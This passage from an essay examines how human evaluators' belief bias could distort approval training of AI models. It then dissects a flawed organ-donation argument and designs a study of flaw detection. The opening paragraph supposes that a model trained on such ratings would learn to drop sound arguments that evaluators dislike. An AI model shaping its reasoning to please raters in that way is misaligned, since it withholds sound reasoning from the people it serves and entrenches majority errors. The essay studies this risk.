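The downside is that readers reject more good arguments, as the students in Sydney did when valid syllogisms had unbelievable conclusions. If moral evaluators behave similarly, approval training will teach a model to avoid some sound arguments because most evaluators dislike their conclusions. This could do lasting harm when the majority is wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, evaluators would have rated many sound arguments against it poorly, and a model trained on their ratings would have learned to stop making them.

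It would help to ask evaluators who reject an argument to name the false premise or the step that doesn't follow. An evaluator who can't may still be right to doubt the conclusion, but hasn't yet found a flaw.

### A worked example

This short argument contains three planted flaws:

> Any fair system of organ donation would save more lives than the present one. Making every adult a donor unless they opt out would save more lives, so it must be fair. Some people object that it would take organs without consent, but anyone who is free to opt out and doesn't has consented. Nobody thinks it's wrong to take a kidney from a living person who consents, so it clearly isn't wrong to take one from a person who consented and has since died.

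The first flaw is an invalid step, which remains even if the factual claim is true and an opt-out system would save lives. Even if every fair system saves more lives, a system can save more lives without being fair. Killing healthy people for their organs, for example, might save more lives. The argument about contract killers contains the same mistake.

Most readers who already support an opt-out system will miss the invalid step. Opponents are more likely to notice it, though the syllogism results suggest that many of them won't. Readers trained to recognize this fallacy should do better, at least if they are asked whether the conclusion follows.

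The second flaw is that "consent" changes meaning. In the fourth sentence, it means not having objected, but in the last sentence, the living person who consents to give a kidney has knowingly said yes. If the word kept its first meaning, the last sentence would be about taking a kidney from a living person who merely hasn't objected, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. People who read each sentence on its own will probably miss this flaw, since both uses sound natural. People who worry about the state's power over their bodies are more likely to question the word, but even they might miss the change in a long essay with pages between the two uses.

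The third flaw is that the argument compares the opt-out system only with the present one. It omits the option of asking every adult to answer yes or no, for example when they apply for a driving licence. This option does not treat silence as consent, so if it saved as many lives, most of the case for the opt-out system would disappear. Supporters have no reason to look for an alternative, and opponents might simply attack what is on the page, so both sides could miss the omission. Readers who already know about the alternative are the most likely to notice that it is missing.

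An evaluator who finds all three flaws can still favour an opt-out system. A better argument for such a system might compare it with the alternative and defend the claim that silence is enough.

### A test of the forecast

Researchers could test the table by writing pairs of moral arguments that are identical except that one contains a flaw and the other repairs it. The pairs would cover each of the six flaws, plus contradiction, which readers usually catch. Each argument would come in a confident and a plain version. Participants would give their opinions some weeks before the study, so that each person could read some arguments for conclusions they liked and some for conclusions they didn't.

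This makes 56 conditions: seven flaws, present or repaired, with a welcome or unwelcome conclusion and in a confident or plain tone. Participants would approve or reject each argument before marking any faults, because asking about faults first could change how they read. Calling a flawed argument flawed would count as a hit, and calling its repaired version flawed would count as a false alarm. Researchers could then calculate d′ and c for each flaw.

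People disagree about whether a contested or tailored premise is false, so no answer key would satisfy everyone. For these two flaws, researchers could instead ask readers which premise a reasonable opponent would reject, and count how often they answer correctly.

The results would support the table if d′ were clearly lower for the six flaws than for the contradiction. They would support the larger forecast if people also approved more of the flawed arguments when the tone was confident or the conclusion was welcome. If a cue raised approval of flawed and repaired arguments alike, stricter instructions might be enough. If people found omissions as often as contradictions, the best-supported row of the table would be wrong. If neither tone nor the reader's opinion affected approval, the fourth step would fail, at least for those two cues.

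A study would have to be large to detect a modest difference between flaws. Suppose a confident tone lowers detection of one flaw by 10 percentage points more than it lowers detection of another. To have an 80% chance of finding this difference, researchers would need roughly 780 judgements of each flaw in each tone. Across all conditions, that comes to about 22,000 judgements, or 1,800 people reading 12 arguments each. They would need more if each person's verdicts tended to be similar. Trained reviewers are harder to recruit than online volunteers, but Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, enrolled 607 reviewers from the medical journal BMJ in a randomised trial of error detection.
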